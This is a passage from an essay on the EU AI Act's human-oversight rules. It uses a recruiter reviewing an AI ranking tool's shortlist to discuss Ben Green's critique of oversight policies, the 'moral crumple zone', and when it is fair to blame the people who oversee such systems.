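Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they share two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as judging which outputs are wrong. The policies also make it look acceptable to use an algorithm that nobody should have adopted, because a human is formally in charge. This creates a false sense of security and shifts attention from the decision to buy the system to the employee who uses it.

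The recruiter's afternoon is an example. If applicants complained about the ranking tool, the employer could truthfully reply that a trained person reviews its output, but the applicants would learn almost nothing from that. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

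Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

In the recruiter's case, the employer could collect such evidence without much difficulty. It could take 200 old applications, push ten strong ones down the ranking, and ask recruiters for a shortlist in five hours. A recruiter who read a random 30 of the lower 180, and recognised four in five of the misplaced candidates in that sample, would find one or two of the ten. The employer would then know, before buying the tool, that its recruiters could not oversee it properly at this pace.

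Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to what Green wants. It will require some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They will have to describe how they will carry out human oversight and notify the authority of the assessment's results. Green wants much more than a description, and ordinary private employers won't have to provide one.

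I think Green's proposal is right about testing, but a test that measured only how many of the tool's errors people caught could block a tool that was better than the alternative, which may be a tired recruiter skimming 200 applications at 90 seconds each. The employer should also run the test without the tool's ranking and compare the shortlists.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over what it did. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone, in Elish's words, "protects the integrity of the technological system".

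Suppose the tool ranks the best candidate 170th, the recruiter never opens the application, and the candidate complains. The recruiter had the training, had the authority to overrule the ranking, and sent the shortlist. Their manager set the deadline and somebody else chose the software, but neither of them made the final decision. Saying that the recruiter failed to review the application would be accurate but very misleading, because it leaves out the deadline and the choice of software.

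The Act places its duties and fines on providers and deployers, so an employed recruiter would not normally owe a fine under Article 26. The blame would reach the recruiter through a disciplinary hearing, a bad reference or a news story. Training can make the recruiter's position worse, because an attendance record helps the employer argue that it did its part, as one did for Richard Rollo's law firm.

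### Why name anyone at all?

Overseers should still be named, even if they end up with the blame. An applicant whom the tool has wrongly rejected needs somebody who can open the file and change the decision. Without such a person, the provider can say that the employer made the decision, the employer can say that it relied on the software, and the rejection stands.

Naming a responsible person can also improve the conditions of the work. A recruiter who has to answer for the shortlist has a strong reason to say at two o'clock that five hours is not enough. The employer has a reason to listen if it faces a fine for inadequate oversight, and once warned, it can't easily claim it didn't know the time was too short. Courts do something similar when they require a lawyer to certify each filing.

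This approach is weak unless the employer has something to lose. Debby Day at Cigna had responsibility and expertise, but someone else controlled the pace. Under Article 26 the employer can be fined, which is an advantage over rules that punish only the person who signs. Whether this works depends on authorities checking how oversight happens in practice, including how many items each person handles, as well as who is assigned to it.

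### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

It is unfair to blame people for not doing what they could not have done. This suggests four conditions for fairly blaming someone who oversees an AI system.

The recruiter must have the authority to reject the ranking and to refuse to send a shortlist they haven't been able to check. Articles 14 and 26 cover the first fairly well but are much less clear about the second, which matters more under time pressure.

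The recruiter needs to see the applications, the reasons for the scores and an honest account of where the tool tends to fail. Article 14 and the rules on instructions should provide most of this once they apply.

The employer has to allow enough time to check every item properly. Checking 200 applications at six minutes each takes 20 hours, so the employer needs four recruiters for the afternoon, a later deadline or a smaller task. It could also accept, and say openly, that people will read only 50, which makes leaving the other 150 unread the employer's decision.

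**Employers should not penalise delay.** A recruiter with a formal right to take longer will not use it if slow work means losing a bonus or a promotion. None of the three articles deals with this. Some recruiters are simply slow, as employers will object, but employers can identify them by having a colleague recheck a sample of the work. A slow recruiter is doing the job if they find more misplaced candidates than the others, and may need help if they don't.

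Even with all four conditions met, the recruiter will miss some errors, as some of the Berlin students did with the evidence open in front of them. It is fair to hold the recruiter responsible for checking with reasonable care, but not for guaranteeing that the shortlist is right. If a condition is missing, the blame should go to whoever could have met it. That is the provider if the tool hid its reasons, or the manager who set the deadline if the recruiter had 90 seconds per application.
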